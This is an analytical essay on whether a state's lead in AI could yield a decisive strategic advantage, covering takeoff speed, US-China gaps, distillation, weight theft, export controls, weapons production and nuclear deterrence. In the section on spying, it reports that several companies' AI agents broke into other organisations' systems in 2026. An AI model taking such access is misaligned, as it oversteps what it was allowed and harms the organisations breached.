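The pressure to skip tests would grow during an intelligence explosion. On the accelerating path with r at 1.4, software takes 4.5 months to double at first, so a rival that kept going during a one-month pause would gain less than a quarter of a doubling. By the tenth doubling, which takes about 12 days, the same pause would let the rival's software double at least three times. A government that could pause for tests early in a takeoff and keep its lead might lose it with the same pause a year later.

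Racing would also slow AI development in some ways. Secrecy slows each project and stops the two sides from learning from each other's published work, and sabotage or war could stop either project. Two governments bidding for chips from the same Taiwanese factories would raise prices more than output. Racing would therefore probably speed up both sides by months, not years, while humans still do much of the research. Once AI does nearly all of it, the largest effect of racing would be to remove pauses that either government might otherwise have chosen.

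## Could a state turn a lead in AI into a decisive strategic advantage?

A lead of a few months would probably not give a state a decisive strategic advantage unless AI made both weapons research and weapons production dozens of times as fast. A two-year lead could be enough with much less acceleration. But the leads that outsiders can measure today are closer to half a year, and rivals have several ways to shorten them.

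### From a lead to dominance

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom compared the length of a takeoff with the leader's head start. Rivals in past technological races were typically a few months to a few years apart. If takeoff lasted days or weeks, the leader would probably finish before anyone else began. If it lasted decades, several projects would advance at the same time.

The full argument that a lead brings dominance has six steps:

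1. One state's AI is months ahead of its rivals' AI.
2. AI systems take over AI research, and progress speeds up.
3. The gap in capability widens, because the leader speeds up first.
4. The leader's AI designs better weapons, hacking tools and factories.
5. The state builds and fields them before its rivals catch up.
6. The rivals have no effective answer.

The argument fails if any of its six steps fails. If each step had an 80% chance of holding, given that the earlier ones held, the chance that all six hold would be about 26%.

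Aschenbrenner argues in "The Free World Must Prevail", a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive as the coalition's technological lead over Iraq in the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, but the coalition's technology was 20 to 30 years ahead, and it won the ground war in 100 hours, losing 31 tanks while Iraq lost more than 3,000. Aschenbrenner thinks a much shorter lead could have the same effect with superintelligence because he expects it to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. In a fast intelligence explosion, he thinks a lead of a few months might be enough.

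The Gulf War is weaker evidence than it appears from these numbers. The coalition needed more than five months to move forces it already owned into position, and it bombed Iraq for over five weeks before the ground war. Iraq had no nuclear weapons, and its army made serious mistakes. The coalition also wanted only to free Kuwait, a much smaller goal than imposing its will on every rival.

### How long leads are today

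The United States is months ahead of China, judging by public models. Epoch AI has estimated that Chinese models trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months from 2023 to 2025, and that models with downloadable weights trailed the best closed ones by about three months. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, has estimated the lag on cyber tasks at four to seven months.

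Rankings can change quickly. Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, ranked third in the world on one widely used index of model capability in July 2026, according to the Associated Press's *As the World Debates the Risks of AI* (2026). By mid-September it had fallen to ninth because American companies had released better models. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at Johns Hopkins University, called the gap between the United States and China "narrow and fragile".

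The gap may be just as narrow in hacking, the skill with the most direct military use. In September Anthropic claimed that Zhipu's GLM-5.3, released in August, had hacking abilities in the same class as its own Mythos models (Ahmed, *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities*, 2026). Anthropic had announced the first Mythos model in April, so if the claim is right, Zhipu was about four months behind. Anthropic competes with Zhipu and favours tighter controls on China, so it had reasons to stress the danger.

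Comparisons of public models could understate the American lead. A developer may use a model internally for months before releasing it, and a trailing developer that trains for the standard tests can seem closer to the leader than it is. A state that controlled a frontier developer would know how far the developer's best internal model was ahead of its public ones, but would still have to guess what its rivals were hiding.

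Predictions that a leader would soon pull away have not yet come true. As an example, Amadori and colleagues quote an Anthropic document for investors, which became public in 2023 and forecast that companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up". As of December 2026, several American companies are still close competitors, and Chinese ones are not far behind. However, humans still direct AI research, so the strongest form of the feedback loop has not yet been tested.

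### Copying and theft

A follower can shorten the lead through distillation, training a model on the answers of a stronger one. A Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents found that distillation had spread from universities into ordinary industry (*China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, The Straits Times). Distillation is common and can be legal. It cannot reproduce all of a leading model's abilities, and the follower still needs a lot of computing power.

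In September, American agencies accused Chinese companies of "aggressive, industrial-scale distillation". Financial Express' *What is AI distillation* reports that Anthropic said it had disrupted further attempts by seven Chinese laboratories since February, all aimed at models on general sale. China called the accusations unfounded. If Anthropic's account is right, a developer could prevent most distillation by keeping its best model private, but it would lose the income from selling it.

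Stealing a model's weights would give a rival the whole model. On 4 December the Financial Times reported that security assessments put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below level 3 on RAND's five-level scale (Daily Sabah, *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*). Level 3 should stop criminal syndicates but not the leading state hackers. Reuters could not verify the report. Experts responded by calling for stronger safeguards and more government oversight (Mehta 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*).

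Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, said after the November elections that China might already be stealing American weights, but he gave no evidence. There is better evidence of theft from a supplier. Fireworks AI, an American company that runs models for more than 10,000 customers, confirmed in November that hackers had reached some customers' incomplete model weights (林, *警惕AI資安風險*, 2026). Investigators linked the break-in to criminals who resell access to AI. In a second attack, on 24 October, the hackers got in through an outside cloud provider, and nobody had identified them when UNN reported it (*Nvidia-backed startup Fireworks AI hacked for the second time in several weeks*, 2026). These attacks show that hackers can target a developer through its suppliers, but not that a state has stolen a frontier model.

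A rival that steals a model one month after the leader finishes it is then about a month behind, however far behind it was before. To stay that close, it must either steal again or have enough chips to keep up. Suppose it has a fifth of the leader's chips, and research speed rises with the square root of compute, as in the earlier example. The rival would do research about 45% as fast as the leader, so in ten months it would make only about 4.5 months' worth of the leader's progress, and the lead would grow back to about 6.5 months.

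Aschenbrenner fears a worse outcome, in which the thief skips safety precautions and overtakes the leader. That could happen if the leader paused for tests, or if the thief had almost as many chips.

### Export controls

Export controls on chips are the main American attempt to lengthen the lead. In 2024 Aschenbrenner estimated that a leading Huawei chip delivered two to three times less performance per dollar than its Nvidia equivalent. If the true figure was 2.5 and both countries spent the same amount, China would get 40% as much compute. With the largest training runs growing fivefold a year, that would put China behind by

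ln 2.5 / ln 5 ≈ 0.92 / 1.61 ≈ 0.57 years

or about seven months. Controls that also limited how many chips China could get would put it further behind.

A shortage of chips would hurt a country more once AI did the research, because the number of researchers would then depend on the number of chips. Today a Chinese developer with fewer chips can partly compensate with talented staff. After full automation, a country with 40% of its rival's compute could run only about 40% as many AI researchers of the same quality, and it would fall further behind every month.

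China has other ways to compensate. Chessen and Martell expect it to use older chips in large numbers, run them more efficiently and draw on abundant data. They also say that China is adding power generation five times as fast as the United States. Aschenbrenner points out that in a decade China built about as much new generating capacity as the United States has in total. Distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs, also lets a developer benefit from computing that someone else paid for.

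On 16 November the US government said it would further restrict China's access to advanced chips, and Wiblin expects majorities of both parties in the new Congress to support stronger controls and action against smuggling. But new restrictions take time to work, because China keeps the chips it already has.

### What a lead is worth

The value of a lead depends on how fast research is going. If research runs at s times the ordinary pace, a lead of L months equals L × s months of ordinary progress. At ten times the ordinary pace, for example, a four-month lead equals 40 months of ordinary progress.

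Weapons take time to build, however. If a state needs D months to turn a design into equipment in the field, its newest weapons reflect what its AI could do D months ago. Compared with what the rival's AI can do now, the fielded weapons are ahead by

s × (L − D)

months of ordinary progress. The table gives the results for a lead of four months.

| Time to build and field | 2 times the ordinary pace | 10 times | 60 times |
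|---|---|---|---|
| None (software only) | 8 months | 40 months | 240 months |
| 1 month | 6 months | 30 months | 180 months |
| 2 months | 4 months | 20 months | 120 months |
| 3 months | 2 months | 10 months | 60 months |
| 4 months or more | None | None | None |

METR's evidence suggests that Anthropic's recent progress has been about twice as fast as the ordinary pace. At that speed, a four-month lead gives a state only eight months of ordinary progress. To match the lower end of the coalition's advantage over Iraq, which was 20 years, a state with a four-month lead would have to do research at 60 times the ordinary pace and build its weapons instantly. A state with a two-year lead would need ten times the ordinary pace. If it spent one of those two years building, its weapons would still be ten years ahead.

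On the accelerating path with r at 1.4, AI research would speed up from ten times today's pace to 60 times in about seven weeks, though this estimate comes from the simple equation, which has no minimum generation time. The gap between leader and follower would also shrink once the leader's software neared its physical limits. A follower on the same path would reach those limits a few months later, unless the leader had already used its advantage to stop the follower.

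The formula also treats AI progress as if it were weapons progress. A model might suggest a thousand missile designs in a day, but engineers would still have to test some of them in flight, and a flight test takes about as long whether a person or a model designed the missile. If weapons research sped up less than AI research, s would be lower for weapons.

Slow production would delay the rival too. If both sides needed two years to build the same weapon, the leader would still field it four months earlier, and the gap between the two arsenals would be the full L × s. But by the time the leader's weapons were ready, the rival would have had equally good AI for 20 months. It could use those months to steal the design, hide its forces, write software to confuse the weapon's sensors, or attack first. Building time therefore matters most when a rival can respond in ways that are faster than building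 new hardware.

### How fast a state can build

New weapons normally take years to field. Lockheed Martin won the contract for the F-35 fighter in 2001, and the first American squadron was ready for combat in 2015. Rendall and colleagues cite Fearon and the defence analyst Paul Scharre for the objection that even brilliant ideas must go through procurement and production before they have any effect. If a weapon ordinarily took five years to field, AI would have to make the whole process 15 times faster for a state to finish it within a four-month lead.

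Even wartime production of a simple design has fallen well short of a 15-fold speed-up. The first American Liberty ship, a basic cargo vessel, took 244 days to build in 1941. Shipyards later cut the average to about 42 days, roughly six times as fast, but this took around two years and many new yards. AI might shorten that learning period by planning factories and training workers, but it would still need machine tools, materials and electricity.

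The American monopoly on atomic bombs lasted 49 months, from July 1945 to August 1949, which is far longer than today's leads in AI, but it did not bring dominance. The Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin in 1948 despite the monopoly. One reason was slow production. The United States had only nine bombs in mid-1946 and about 50 in mid-1948, and few aircraft that could carry them. American leaders were also unwilling to start a war to preserve the monopoly. The comparison with AI is limited because bombs could not help design better bombs, the way AI systems might help design better AI in an intelligence explosion.

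A state could avoid most of the delay of building new weapons by upgrading those it already had. New software can make drones better at finding targets without a new factory, although their range and number stay the same. Aschenbrenner's most ambitious examples, such as billions of drones and thousands of interceptors for each enemy missile, would need an enormous expansion of industry.

### Hacking and codebreaking

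Cyber tools don't have to be manufactured, so they are the best candidate for turning a short lead into an advantage. On 2 December 2026, American security agencies said AI companies had told them of "recent discoveries" affecting some encryption now in use. The agencies said there was no immediate and widespread threat (Matishak and Martin, *Feds*, 2026), but the National Security Agency urged operators of classified and military networks to switch to stronger encryption at once.

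An attacker with a new method of breaking encryption could use it as soon as it had enough computing power, while the defender would need time to replace software and equipment across thousands of systems. *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings* (Sabin, 2026) reports that the agency also warned that adversaries were already collecting encrypted data to read later. Upgrading would not protect the data they have already copied.

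The companies reported what they had found, and their public warning also helps other countries protect themselves. A state seeking dominance would have kept such a discovery secret and read its rivals' messages for as long as possible. Secrecy would also have left the state's own networks exposed to anyone else who made the same discovery. With leads of a few months, another country or company would probably have made it.

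Disarming a rival through hacking is much harder than reading its messages. Many important military systems are not connected to the internet, and an attack often reveals the flaw it uses, so the victim can repair it. To gain a decisive advantage through hacking alone, a state would have to disable many separate systems at nearly the same time. To overcome nuclear deterrence, it would also have to disable the systems that control the rival's nuclear weapons.

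### Outgrowing everyone else

Bostrom's definition of a decisive strategic advantage covers technological "and other advantages", so a state might gain one without a war. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), a self-described speculative essay from a research institute, considers whether the leader in AI could become much richer than everyone else. Countries now tend to grow exponentially, so a country with twice its neighbour's output keeps that ratio if both grow at the same rate. If AI and robots did all the work, an economy could turn its output into more workers, and larger economies might grow faster than smaller ones.

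Forethought uses the equation

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

where Y₀ is starting output and k is a constant. The growth rate is always k times current output. Suppose a bloc with 60% of world output grows at 20% a year at first, while everyone else, with 40%, grows at 13%. The bloc's share reaches 67% after two and a half years, 86% after four and a half, and 98% just before the end of the fifth year. The equation then gives infinite output, so it can describe only part of the process. Most economists do not expect AGI to speed up growth much at all.

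In this model, a country needs more than half of world output to outgrow the rest of the world, because the other countries could trade with one another and grow as one economy. The United States produces about a quarter. Forethought notes that Britain's share rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution and estimates that a similar rise would take the American share to about 70%. A share of one quarter cannot grow eightfold, but multiplying the ratio of American to foreign output by eight gives 73%. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half.

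Cutting off trade would be expensive because no country makes everything it needs. In one of Forethought's examples, output everywhere temporarily falls to a third of its previous level. A government might accept that if its economy could soon double every year, or it might separate gradually. Any partners that separated with it would have reason to worry that the group could split again. If 51 out of 100 people outgrew the other 49, for example, 26 of the 51 could then leave the rest behind. A single country's government could prevent such a split more easily than an alliance could.

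Forethought finds technological diffusion the most convincing objection. Countries that are behind can copy what the leader had to discover, as Japan and China did in the twentieth century. American AI companies would also want to sell their services abroad, where most of the world's factories and workers are. For example, an American AI might tell German workers how to build advanced robots, which would then be in Germany. To prevent this, the US government would have to block very profitable sales by its own companies. Forethought concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a large and well-coordinated effort to block diffusion.

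Economic dominance would also take longer than most current leads last. Forethought expects physical capital such as factories and robots to double about once a year soon after AGI. At that rate, a country with a four-month lead would add only 26% to its stock during the lead. Growth could be much faster if a software intelligence explosion came first. In one example, a single company's $1 trillion of capital doubles every month and exceeds the rest of the world's $400 trillion after nine months. Forethought considers this unlikely but possible if the government did not intervene.

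### Spying on an AI workforce

Some critics cited by Rendall and colleagues think espionage would make any advantage short-lived. A LessWrong commenter replying to Forethought's essay *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* disagrees. Once AI systems do all the research, the commenter argues, no human employee will know the important secrets, so spies will have nobody to recruit. The commenter also expects the leader to be much harder to hack because its AI is better. On this view, even a small country with a head start of years, or perhaps months, could outgrow the world, provided nobody attacked it or imposed a severe trade embargo.

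That argument is plausible late in an intelligence explosion but much weaker at the start. Human researchers know the methods until AI takes over the research, and a rival could steal the weights before then. The commenter also assumes that it is easy to stop AI systems from leaking. Developers cannot take that for granted, because several companies' agents broke into other organisations' systems in 2026.

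### The adoption objection

Chessen and Martell reject the idea that AGI is a "wonder weapon" whose mere existence would bring a decisive advantage, because they expect it to be useful in so many fields. They follow the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, who argues that a country's technological power depends mostly on how widely it uses a technology, regardless of who invented it.

A new technology can spread slowly, as electricity did. Thomas Edison opened his first power stations in 1882, but electric motors provided less than 5% of the power in American factories in 1899 and about half by 1920. Owners had to redesign their buildings and working methods before they gained much from electricity. If AI follows this pattern, a lead of a few months in the best model will matter little. China's plan to spread AI devices and agents through most of its economy by 2030 may then strengthen it more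 than a slightly better model would.

People who expect a decisive advantage reply that AGI could help with its own adoption. A capable AI could write the new software, train the staff and answer their questions, whereas an electric motor could not redesign a factory. The AI would still need permission to act, which managers, regulators and generals may be slow to give.

A state might also gain a military advantage with very little adoption of AI. A few hundred specialists could use an AI to find flaws in enemy networks while the rest of the economy carried on as before. Ding's argument is therefore a stronger objection to the idea of gaining a decisive advantage through the economy than through a sudden breakthrough in cyber operations or submarine detection. The atomic bomb did not depend on wide adoption either, although the United States could not dictate to the Soviet Union even when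 it was the only country with the bomb.

### What state control would change

Secrecy could lengthen a state's lead. A private company has to sell its models, which lets rivals distil them, and it often reveals useful ideas when it advertises them. According to Forethought, OpenAI's announcement of its o1 model in 2024 made similar systems much easier to build, partly because it included a graph showing how performance rose with the computing power used to answer. A state project could keep both its models and such findings secret.

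Suppose secrecy doubled a four-month lead to eight months but cut research from ten times the ordinary pace to seven. The lead would then equal 56 months of ordinary progress instead of 40. If the state had to spend three months of its lead building weapons, the gain from secrecy would be larger, because the research time left would produce 35 months of progress instead of 10. If building took no time, secrecy would stop helping once it cut research below five times the ordinary pace. The state would also have to replace the income from sales, or the project would have less money for chips.

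A military could shorten the time it takes to put a new model to use, because it already has weapons, trained operators and classified networks. The Pentagon's AI platform reaches up to two million people a week, and giving them a better model might take days. Putting the same model in control of missiles would take much longer, because officers would want proof that it worked and did not endanger their own side.

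State control would matter even more for blocking diffusion. Companies that compete for customers have little reason to refuse profitable foreign sales, whereas a government could ban them, direct the best chips to its own project and coordinate restrictions with allies. Such a policy would be hard to hide and would cost many people at home and abroad a lot of money. Forethought therefore thinks a government would be most likely to try it if an alliance of democracies wanted to outgrow authoritarian rivals, or if a small group had seized power and used obedient AI systems to run the state.

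## Would nuclear deterrence hold against a state with much better AI?

Nuclear deterrence would probably hold against a state whose AI was only a few months ahead of its rivals'. To disarm a major nuclear power, the state would have to stop hundreds of weapons almost at once, and much of the equipment for that takes years to build. A lead of several years might be enough to do this, especially against a country without a strong AI industry. Long before then, fear of a disarming attack could push nuclear states to act on warnings that might be false, or to automate part of the decision to launch.

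### Why retaliation limits what a lead can buy

A second-strike capability is the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after a nuclear attack. James Fearon explains why it matters in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, RAND, 2025). Before nuclear weapons, an army usually had to defeat the enemy's army to threaten the enemy's cities, so the side with more soldiers and factories could often impose its terms. A nuclear state can destroy cities without winning a battle. Fearon compares a conventional war to a wrestling match and a nuclear crisis to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. The weaker side can win the auction if it cares more about the outcome.

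North Korea shows that nuclear deterrence can hold against much stronger states. It has about 7% of the population of the United States. In a November 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, Sam Winter-Levy, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, said that the American and South Korean economies together are about 1,000 times the size of North Korea's, but the two countries have had little success in coercing it on matters it cares about. If AI made the American economy ten times larger, North Korea's missiles could still reach the same cities they can reach now.

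Nuclear deterrence protects only what a state would risk nuclear war for, mainly its territory and the survival of its government. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, point out that American nuclear weapons did not stop Russia from invading Ukraine. They expect a state with far better AI to win proxy wars and conflicts over less vital interests. If China won the AI race, for example, the United States might be unable to stop it from expanding in the South China Sea but could still deter an invasion of American territory.

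To escape this limit, a state would have to prevent almost all retaliation. It could destroy the enemy's weapons in a counterforce strike, disable the systems that control them, or intercept the missiles. A realistic plan would probably combine all three.

### The arithmetic of retaliation

China had about 600 nuclear warheads in 2025, according to a Pentagon estimate cited in Pimpale's *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*. Suppose that all 600 could reach the attacker, that a surprise attack destroyed 95% of them before launch, and that missile defences intercepted half of the rest. The number arriving would be

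600 × (1 − 0.95) × (1 − 0.5) = 15

The table gives the average number of arriving warheads for other rates of success.

| Destroyed before launch | None of the rest intercepted | Half intercepted | 90% intercepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 60 | 30 | 6 |
| 95% | 30 | 15 | 3 |
| 99% | 6 | 3 | 0.6 |

Even the best result in the table is dangerous for the attacker. If six warheads survive and each has a 10% chance of getting through, the chance that at least one arrives is 1 − 0.9⁶, or 47%. The example overstates the threat from China in one respect, because some of its warheads are in storage or on missiles that cannot reach the United States. Russia and the United States each have several times as many warheads as China, so at the same percentages many more would survive.

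### Finding submarines

Submarines are the hardest part of a nuclear arsenal to find. Seawater blocks radar, so navies listen for them, and only low-pitched sound travels far. Modern submarines are very quiet, can stay submerged for months and have tens of millions of square miles of ocean to hide in. In 2009 a British and a French missile submarine collided in the Atlantic, apparently because neither had detected the other.

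Suppose a country has N submarines at sea and an attacker can destroy each one with probability p. If the losses are independent, the chance of destroying all of them is p^N. For four submarines, this gives

0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66 and 0.99⁴ ≈ 0.96

An attacker who was 90% sure of destroying each submarine would therefore miss at least one about a third of the time. At 99%, the attacker would still fail about once in 25 attempts. Winter-Levy notes that one submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads. China's submarines have 12 missiles each and carry fewer warheads, but even one submarine could devastate several cities.

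The losses would be correlated if they all depended on one breakthrough in detection. Suppose a new satellite radar has a 90% chance of working, and reveals every submarine if it works and none if it doesn't. The chance of finding any particular submarine is still 90%, but the chance of finding all four rises from 66% to 90%. The chance of finding none also rises, from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 10. Because every loss depends on the radar, a single countermeasure against it could save the whole fleet.

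The United States came close to such a success during the Cold War. It placed underwater microphones in the gap between Greenland, Iceland and Britain, which many Soviet submarines had to pass through, and sent its own submarines to follow them. Pimpale quotes an American admiral who said that in the mid-1980s his command knew exactly where the Soviet missile submarines in his area were. But in 2018 a retired naval intelligence officer doubted that in a crisis the United States could reliably find even China's submarines, which are noisier than Russia's.

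AI could help find submarines by combining faint signals from many kinds of sensor. Pimpale proposes satellites that use radar to detect submarine wakes, and others that use lasers to see up to 200 metres below the surface in clear weather. Underwater drones would then follow each submarine. He estimates an attacker could field enough of this equipment in two to four years if AI greatly sped up design and production.

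Several things could stop an attacker from finding submarines with underwater drones and sensors. Winter-Levy says that most underwater drones have limited endurance and cannot communicate far without giving themselves away, and that an attacker would have to place some sensors where the defender could destroy them. The defender could play recordings of submarines through underwater loudspeakers, or keep its submarines in waters its navy controls. Fearon passes on a suggestion that countries could even put missile submarines in large lakes, such as Lake Superior or Lake Baikal. Loudspeakers might be ready within months, but a new class of submarine usually takes more than ten years.

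The attacker must also know where each submarine will be when the attacker's weapons arrive. According to Pimpale, a one-megaton nuclear depth charge can destroy a submarine within 2.25 miles. During a missile's half-hour flight, a submarine moving at 20 knots could travel 11.5 miles in any direction. Covering that circle would take more than 26 warheads, so an attacker with an arsenal of China's size would not have enough warheads to do this for many submarines.

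### Mobile launchers and silos

Russia and China also carry missiles on large trucks, which can hide in tunnels, under bridges or beneath netting. In peacetime the trucks mostly stay in known garrisons, where a surprise attack could destroy them, but they would disperse in a crisis. An attacker would then have to find them all deep inside enemy territory within minutes or hours.

AI may be more helpful for finding truck-mounted missile launchers than for finding submarines. The United States probably collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can study, and AI could search them for launchers. This software could improve in weeks without a rival noticing. It would still depend on satellites passing overhead often enough, and a larger constellation could take years to build.

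The countermeasures are cheap and do not require advanced AI. A state could cover more roads with netting, drive its launchers faster or build dummy launchers. If it had four convincing dummies for every real launcher, an attacker who couldn't tell them apart would need five times as many weapons. Netting and dummies could be ready in weeks or months, although tunnels would take longer. RAND researcher Edward Geist argues that AI would also make deception more effective. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* describes his view of AI as a "fog of war machine" that helps deterrence hold.

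Silos are much easier to find because they stay in one place, but their thick concrete protects them unless a warhead explodes very close. Better accuracy can make up for a smaller explosion, because the distance at which a blast can destroy a silo grows only with the cube root of the weapon's explosive power. A warhead that lands half as far from the silo needs only an eighth of the power.

In *The New Era of Counterforce*, Lieber and Press (2017) argued that more accurate weapons and better remote sensing were already weakening deterrence, before modern AI, by making it harder for states to hide and protect their arsenals. They wanted the United States to improve its ability to attack enemy nuclear forces. Snyder, Pelopidas and colleagues (2019) objected in *New Era or New Error?* that the argument had no valid technical basis when applied to American missile submarines. The objection is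 serious because an attack that destroyed every American silo but missed the submarines would still bring massive retaliation.

A defender can protect its silo-based missiles by launching on warning, which means firing them when sensors indicate an attack, before any warhead lands. A missile fired from one continent to another takes about 30 minutes to arrive, but one fired on a low path from a submarine near the coast could arrive within ten. Pimpale thinks leaders would need at least 15 minutes to assess the attack and order a response. Attackers already have the technology for such a strike, so AI would add relatively little. A defender could adopt launch on warning almost immediately, whereas building more silos would take years.

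### Missile defence

An attacker could tolerate a few surviving missiles if it could shoot them down. This is difficult because the warheads move at about 20 times the speed of sound, and in space a light decoy follows the same path as a heavy warhead. Pimpale reports that the United States has 44 interceptors designed to stop long-range missiles, each with about a 55% chance of hitting. If it fired four at each warhead, it would have a 96% chance of stopping each one, assuming the misses were independent. It could then engage only 11 warheads, and the chance of stopping all 11 would be about 63%.

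Interceptors in space could hit a missile while its engine was still burning, before it released any decoys. But they would orbit the Earth, so only a few would be close enough to any given launch. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, an essay on AI and deterrence, estimates that reliably destroying one North Korean Hwasong-18 would take a constellation of more than 1,600 interceptors. Pimpale thinks that AI could make a constellation of about 100,000 affordable. At 1,600 per missile, that would stop about 60 similar missiles launched together from one area, and fewer if they had faster engines. A defence of that size could not stop a full Russian attack, but it might stop the missiles left after a successful first strike.

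Such a project would be hard to hide and slow to build. The Trump administration has estimated that Golden Dome, its planned missile shield, would take three years, an estimate the essay calls generous. By then a rival could have added missiles and decoys, or found another way to deliver its bombs. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that could attack coastal cities. Fearon suggests that a desperate state could also smuggle small bombs into the enemy's country in advance.

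### Attacks on command systems

An attacker might also stop the order to retaliate from reaching the weapons. The American nuclear command network has more than 150 systems, including satellites, radars, aircraft and bunkers. Much of it is isolated from the internet, and some command bunkers in the nuclear states are as deep as 700 metres. A cyberattack could work within minutes if the attacker already had access, but getting access secretly could take much longer.

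Winter-Levy considers cyberattack the most plausible way for AI to weaken these systems, and also the most uncertain. An attacker couldn't test its malware on the real network without risking discovery, and a discovered attack might look like the start of a nuclear war. The attacker would have to practise on a model of the network based on incomplete intelligence. The defender could also use AI to find the same flaws first.

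Encryption is easier to protect, although recent discoveries affect some current methods. Fearon suggests combining strong encryption with printed tables of random codes that only the sender and receiver hold. If officers use each code once and keep it secret, no computer can break it, however good its AI. The military would have to distribute the tables in advance, which might take weeks or months.

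Cutting communications would probably be more likely to delay retaliation than to prevent it. British submarines carry letters from the prime minister with instructions in case an attack destroys the government. Russia's Perimeter system is also meant to ensure retaliation if the country's leaders are dead. Winter-Levy says it was designed to retaliate automatically, but Pimpale thinks it only passes the decision to officers in a bunker. A delay could still help an attacker whose other weapons were about to destroy the silos. Pimpale roughly estimates that killing a country's leaders would add ten minutes to its response time.

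### How many warheads are enough to deter?

It is impossible to calculate whether 15 arriving warheads would be enough to deter an attack. Under mutually assured destruction, the dominant theory among academics, even a small fraction of Russia's or China's arsenal would do unacceptable damage, so destroying 90% of the arsenal would gain the attacker little. American policy has long relied more on damage limitation, in which losing two cities is very different from losing 20. Winter-Levy calls the disagreement political, because what counts as unacceptable depends on the leader and on what is at stake.

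The Cuban missile crisis suggests that a fairly small surviving force can deter. Robert McNamara, then the American defence secretary, later said that the United States had about 5,000 strategic warheads in 1962 and the Soviet Union about 300. American leaders still did not believe they could safely attack first, because some Soviet weapons would probably have survived. Uncertainty about whether weapons would survive also matters. *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change* explains that optimists about deterrence think even a vulnerable arsenal has a large effect.

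However, a state might gain bargaining power from AI without launching anything, and well before it could disarm a rival. If both sides believed that AI had cut the number of warheads likely to hit the state in retaliation from 300 to five, its threats would be more credible, and its rival might give way in a crisis. A government that cared little about its own citizens might also accept losses that an elected one would not.

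### Would cheap hardware favour the attacker?

*An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) argues that the main obstacles to a disarming strike have been cost and scale, and that AI could remove both by the mid-2030s. Pimpale illustrates this with the cost-exchange ratio, which compares the cost of adding a weapon with the cost of countering it. If a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor costs $10 million, the defence loses the competition. If AI cut the interceptor's cost to $100,000 while the rival's missiles still cost $1 million, the defence would win.

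But that example needs a hundredfold fall in cost, and the essay predicts only a tenfold fall for military hardware. After a tenfold fall, the interceptor and the missile would cost the same. The cost ratio would be much worse for interceptors in space, because stopping one missile would take 1,600 of them, which would cost $160 million even at $100,000 each.

Pimpale supports his forecast with the accounts of two rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace. Research and development make up 28% to 48% of their spending, and administration and sales another 21% to 22%. The remaining 31% to 51% goes on producing and launching the rockets. If AI did all the research, development, administration and sales work for free, total costs would fall to between a third and a half of today's level. To cut total costs tenfold, AI would also have to remove roughly 70% to 80% of production and launch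 costs. Pimpale expects some of this saving to come from cheaper parts. For example, a device that helps orient a satellite can cost over $100,000, although its components may cost only a few thousand. Such savings are possible but would require AI to cut costs throughout the supply chain, including at factories that still need workers and machines.

Fearon's objection is more about reliability than cost. A disarming strike would involve thousands of steps that nobody could test together, so even a superintelligent AI could not reliably estimate the strike's chance of success. Lalwani asks whether a president would believe an AI that claimed to be certain where every Chinese nuclear weapon was. Cheaper sensors would partly answer Fearon's objection by letting an attacker practise finding submarines in peacetime, but the attacker still couldn't rehearse destroying them all at once.

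### Who would have time to respond

These positions differ most over whether defenders can adapt quickly enough.

| Author or essay | Would deterrence survive? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Fearon | Yes, between well-prepared nuclear states | Nobody can test a disarming strike, and defenders have many alternatives |
| Winter-Levy and Lalwani | Probably, though dangerous gaps could open | Defenders have cheap countermeasures and strong reasons to use them |
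| Goldstein and Salib | Uncertain | Nuclear weapons are simple and hard to hack, but AI might find a way |
| *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* | For a time | A state without comparable AI eventually falls too far behind |
| Pimpale | Perhaps not after the mid-2030s | AI makes military hardware cheap for the leader first |

Pimpale estimates that a state would need two to five years to prepare a disarming strike after gaining a large enough lead in AI. The measurable American lead over China is closer to half a year, so China would have equally good AI in time to design countermeasures. Pimpale thinks the lead may widen as AI speeds up its own development and governments stop secrets from leaking. Unless it widens, his scenario does not fit the United States and China.

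A very fast takeoff would widen the capability gap but would not remove all the delays. Winter-Levy expects armed forces to need time for testing and planning however quickly the technology changes. He also distinguishes advances that a rival can see from those it can't. The United States could get much better at analysing its existing satellite images without Russia or China knowing, but no state could secretly fill the oceans with sensors or put large numbers of interceptors in orbit. A hidden breakthrough is therefore most likely to threaten mobile launchers, which are only one part of the Russian and Chinese arsenals. Pimpale suggests that a state could disguise some of the equipment, for instance by adding radar to a network of communications satellites, but a single spy could reveal the plan.

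Russia is in a weaker position than China because it has no frontier developer. Pimpale expects it to rely on downloadable models several years behind the best. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* predicts that the United States probably could not overcome China's deterrent, but that Russia's economy and armed forces would gradually become obsolete unless another country supplied it with advanced AI. Smaller nuclear powers would be easier to disarm because they have fewer warheads and less varied forces.

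Economic decline alone might not expose Russia to attack, since North Korea has deterred invasion for years despite its tiny economy. The Soviet Union, the essay's example, collapsed in 1991 with thousands of nuclear weapons intact. Its collapse is good evidence that nuclear weapons cannot hold a state together, but it does little to show that a richer rival could force a nuclear-armed state to surrender.

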